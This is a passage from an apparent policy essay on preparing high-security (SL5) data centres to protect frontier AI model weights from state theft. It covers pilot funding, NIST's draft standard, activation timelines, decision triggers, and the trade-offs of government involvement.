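He also expects attackers to adopt new AI tools faster than defenders, who have to evaluate a tool, get approval and install it across critical systems. This is a reason to prepare early, no matter who pays.

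Another problem with pilots is that everyone can learn from them, including developers that didn't pay for them. Suppose a pilot facility costs $500 million and its lessons are worth $200 million to each of five developers. The pilot is worth $1 billion in total, but a developer that built it alone would lose $300 million, so each would prefer to wait for another to build it. A government could solve this by paying for the pilot, or the five developers could pay $100 million each, if they could agree to.

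The case for subsidising full-scale sites is weaker because the companies are so rich. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reported that Anthropic's leaked prospectus laid out a path to a valuation above $2 trillion. OpenAI was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion. Such companies could probably pay for secure sites if their rivals had to do the same, so a shared requirement would address the competition problem about as well as public money would. Public money is easier to justify for standards, pilots and testing, because no single company can keep most of the benefit.

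### Ready to build or ready to activate

The SL5 Task Force pursues the same goal. According to *About the SL5 Task Force and this standard* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), about 100 people do its technical work, and it aims to make it possible for a lab to activate SL5 within six months of choosing to.

The task force has given other figures. Its host's project page lists three to six months, and *Lisa Thiergart*, a biography from the Institute for Security and Technology, gives one to three months. The project page mentions only about 50 participants, so it is probably older, and the group may have relaxed its target as it learned more.

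A lab could meet any of these targets only if it already had a suitable building, chips and staff. Being ready to activate SL5 is therefore very different from being ready to build it. The times below are rough judgements based on the published estimates.

| What is ready | What still has to happen | Time left |
|---|---|---|
| Designs, standards and a tested pilot | Construction, chip orders, staff vetting, installation | Two years or more |
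| A shielded building and suitable chips | Staff vetting, installation, testing | Perhaps a year |
| A complete site working at a lower security level | Moving the work, cutting connections, final tests | Six months or less, if the task force succeeds |

Nevo's feasibility study and pilots would get the country to the first row fairly cheaply. Reaching the last row would require much of the tens of billions, so "prepare now and decide later" can cost more than it sounds. A developer that leaves SL5 switched off mainly saves research time, because it has already paid to build it.

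The developer could use the building as an ordinary data centre until it needed SL5, but a state could tamper with the site's firmware, the low-level software that controls hardware, during those years. Guo and Tomlinson warn that firmware attacks can survive a reinstalled operating system and even replaced disks. Malicious firmware planted before the developer isolated the network could therefore remain inside it afterwards.

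So the developer has to check its suppliers, guard the machines and verify their firmware from the first day, without waiting for activation. It can more safely postpone cutting off the network and restricting how researchers work, as long as the site doesn't yet hold a model worth stealing.

### Government standards and funding

The US government's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for new technical standards for high-security AI data centres. Guo and Tomlinson's NIST draft, SP 800-239, followed a year later. They wrote it for NIST's computing laboratory and CAISI, the government's centre for AI standards, and the public could comment on it until 25 September 2026.

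Guo and Tomlinson compare AI data centres with scientific supercomputers, for which NIST already has security guidance, and look for gaps. They recommend logging users' queries and the models' responses, checking every user and program continuously instead of trusting anything already inside the network, and requiring a person to approve critical actions. These are sensible basics, but they fall far short of a design that could stop a top-priority state operation, partly because the draft doesn't cover buildings or staff.

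The guidance is voluntary for companies. The law firm Wiley Rein points out in *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026) that the final version may still end up in government contracts, as other NIST publications have. That would give companies a commercial reason to comply without a new law. It would have less influence on a developer that could afford to lose government business.

NIST also held an online workshop on 22 and 23 July. According to NIST's *Securing AI Data Center* (2026), it organised the event with CAISI and the Pentagon's supercomputing programme. The agenda, published by NIST (2026), included talks by:

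- Thiergart on the SL5 standard
- Jair Aguirre of RAND on RAND's SL3 standard
- Tomlinson on a framework for CAISI's own data centre standard
- Luis Cosio of the SL5 Task Force on adapting the rules for classified rooms to AI data centres.

RAND's SL3 standard may be the most useful of these in the short term, because leading developers are thought to be at or just below that level. A developer could use it to fix its present weaknesses while it prepares the slow parts of SL5. IAPS similarly recommends developing a standard in phases, starting with current best practice.

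The government has also taken small steps on money and staff. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), an executive order of 2 June, directs budget officials to look for existing grants that could support AI tools for finding software flaws, and directs the government's personnel office to expand its hiring of cybersecurity specialists. Both steps could help, but neither funds a secure data centre, and NIST's draft and workshop don't either. RAND was still recommending prototypes in August, the year after Nevo proposed small pilots.

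So the government has begun some of the cheap preparation, but these steps alone don't satisfy the table's first row, which requires a tested pilot and finished standards.

### What it costs to stay ready

A finished site would need money every year, because staff leave and their replacements need vetting, chips become obsolete, and attackers learn new methods. The SL5 standard is still at version 0.1, and Thiergart and colleagues say standards for frontier AI have to be updateable. A site built to the 2026 version might need expensive changes by 2029.

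Suppose, using invented figures, that a finished SL5 site costs $500 million a year to keep ready but switched off, and $3 billion a year to run under full restrictions, mostly because they slow research. Leaving the restrictions off saves $2.5 billion a year. A developer would have to weigh that saving against the risk that a model worth protecting appears with less warning than activation takes, and a state steals it before the restrictions are in place.

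| Yearly chance of a theft before activation is complete | Leaving SL5 off is cheaper if the theft costs less than |
|---|---|
| 1% | $250 billion |
| 2% | $125 billion |
| 10% | $25 billion |
| 20% | $12.5 billion |

The option to harden quickly is therefore most valuable to a developer that can expect plenty of warning. A developer that might discover a dangerous ability only after training has more reason to leave the protection on, at least for its most capable unreleased models.

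Upkeep also has to include practice, because a lab that has never activated SL5 doesn't know whether it needs six months or 18 to do so. It could learn a lot by moving one research team and one model onto the isolated network for a few weeks. Nevo's quarterly attacks would also show whether defences designed a few years earlier still worked.

### Who would switch it on

The task force leaves the decision to the labs. Nevo leaves it open, saying the government could require companies to use the tools, reward them for doing so, or let them choose. Government agencies could also apply the tools themselves after receiving a model from a company.

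Mitch and colleagues describe four ways to organise AI security, which differ in who would decide whether to activate SL5. Under government-enforced standards, a regulator could presumably order a developer to activate it. If the government authorised developers to supply federal agencies, it could make activation a condition of their contracts. An industry consortium that certified companies could withdraw a company's certificate. Under self-regulation, each company would decide for itself, although the government might help with standards and intelligence.

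American policy is currently closest to self-regulation. On 29 September, President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, Trump's preferred term for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that under the accord, companies should have internal controls, a team that checks them, an outside auditor and a board committee. The controls are meant to catch dangerous abilities and models that break into other systems. The article mentions no requirement to protect model weights from theft.

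The accord creates no legal duties, and Trump called it "morally binding". But it leaves room for later laws, and the companies agreed to meet regularly to set standards. Nvidia's chief executive signed it, so developers could use those meetings to ask for the chip security features that take years to arrive.

The government's new AI agency might eventually play a role. Trump announced an "AI Force" on 19 September and likened it to the Space Force (ABC News, 2026, *Trump says he will form new 'AI Force'*). Three days later, *Trump wants an 'AI Force.' What would that actually look like?* (Graham, 2026) found few details about its mission, authority or place in government. By early October it had become the "Super Intelligence Force" and had an AI czar to lead it (Chen, 2026, *Trump announces an AI czar for his newly created 'Super Intelligence Force'*). None of this gives it clear responsibility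 for protecting model weights. Trump also seems unlikely to order an expensive activation on uncertain evidence, since he still calls fears about AI a "hoax".

### Which signal, and how much time it leaves

The June order gave security agencies and other departments 60 days to set up classified tests of models' advanced hacking abilities and to decide when a model counts as a "covered frontier model", according to Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026). The government could use that label to decide when a model needs SL5.

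It would be an incomplete signal, because the tests might miss a model that could speed up AI research enormously without being an exceptional hacker. The order also calls for access to models before their launch, but that access could still come months after a thief could first copy the weights. Because the tests are classified, outsiders might not know that a model had crossed the threshold and nobody had acted.

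Even a good signal must come early enough to leave time for a decision. If a model acquires a dangerous ability nine months before the need date, the time left to decide depends on how quickly a test detects the ability and how long activation takes.

| Activation time | Time to decide if a test detects the ability at once | Time to decide if a test detects it six months later |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 8 months | 2 months |
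| 3 months | 6 months | None |
| 6 months | 3 months | None, and protection is 3 months late |

The difference between the task force's stated targets could therefore determine whether a lab can harden in time. If detection comes late, a lab that needs six months to harden is too slow even if its executives decide to do so the same day.

Companies can decide quickly when they want to. OpenAI announced stricter controls for Astra the day after concluding that it couldn't rule out Critical hacking abilities. But adopting SL5 would be a far more painful decision, and Karnofsky felt great pressure at Anthropic to conclude that a model hadn't crossed a threshold. Having the option to harden quickly might even make a company less careful, because executives could tell themselves that full protection was only six months away and keep training.

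One remedy is to decide in advance. A specified test result could start the activation automatically, with a named official or executive allowed two weeks to stop it. Someone would then have to take responsibility for leaving the model exposed, rather than for slowing the company down as they do now. The drawback would be an occasional false alarm, which might disrupt research for months.

Starting activation might also prompt a state with a spy inside the company to steal the model immediately, before its chance disappears. The developer should therefore limit outgoing data and access to the weights on the first day, before it begins the slower steps.

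### Government help and government control

A government that provides the protection could also gain power over the companies and their models, which would matter in a dispute like the one between the Pentagon and Anthropic. Style Magazine's *Trump signs executive order asking for access to new AI models* reports that the Pentagon blacklisted the company and called it a "supply chain risk" after the two disagreed about guardrails for Anthropic's models on classified military systems. If Anthropic's best model had been in a government-owned data centre during that dispute, the government would have controlled the building that housed it.

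Nevo would also limit physical access to vetted people needed to run the site. This makes sense against spies, but it could keep out independent evaluators such as METR. The public would then know less about the most powerful models just as those models became more important. This adds to Ladish's worry about a government monopoly on the technology.

The main reply is that a company can't reach SL5 without abilities that only states have. Thiergart and colleagues think government involvement may be necessary because some of their requirements approximate what governments can do. Nevo wants the NSA, the military's Cyber Command and the CIA to carry out the quarterly test attacks he proposes, using zero-days, physical break-ins and real employees' passwords. He says commercial testers can't replicate some of these techniques. Intelligence agencies may also know that a foreign service is trying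 to recruit a particular engineer, which the employer would be unlikely to discover.

This is a convincing case for government help, but it doesn't show that the government has to own the data centre. A company could own and run its site while agencies tested the defences, helped vet staff and shared warnings. Nevo's own proposal allows companies to use the tools directly.

Helping companies would still give the agencies some leverage over them. The agencies could refuse to clear a company's staff, and their testers would learn how to break in. The agencies would also have a conflict of interest when testing. If the NSA uses a secret software flaw to get into a lab, it has to reveal the flaw so that the lab can fix it, and may then be unable to use it against foreign targets. The NSA might hold back its best methods, and the lab would then think it was safer than it was.

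Written terms could reduce these risks, for example by stating who owns the weights, who may remove them, when outside evaluators can enter and how a company can appeal a refused clearance. A developer has more bargaining power before an emergency than during one, so it should negotiate these terms while it is still designing the building.
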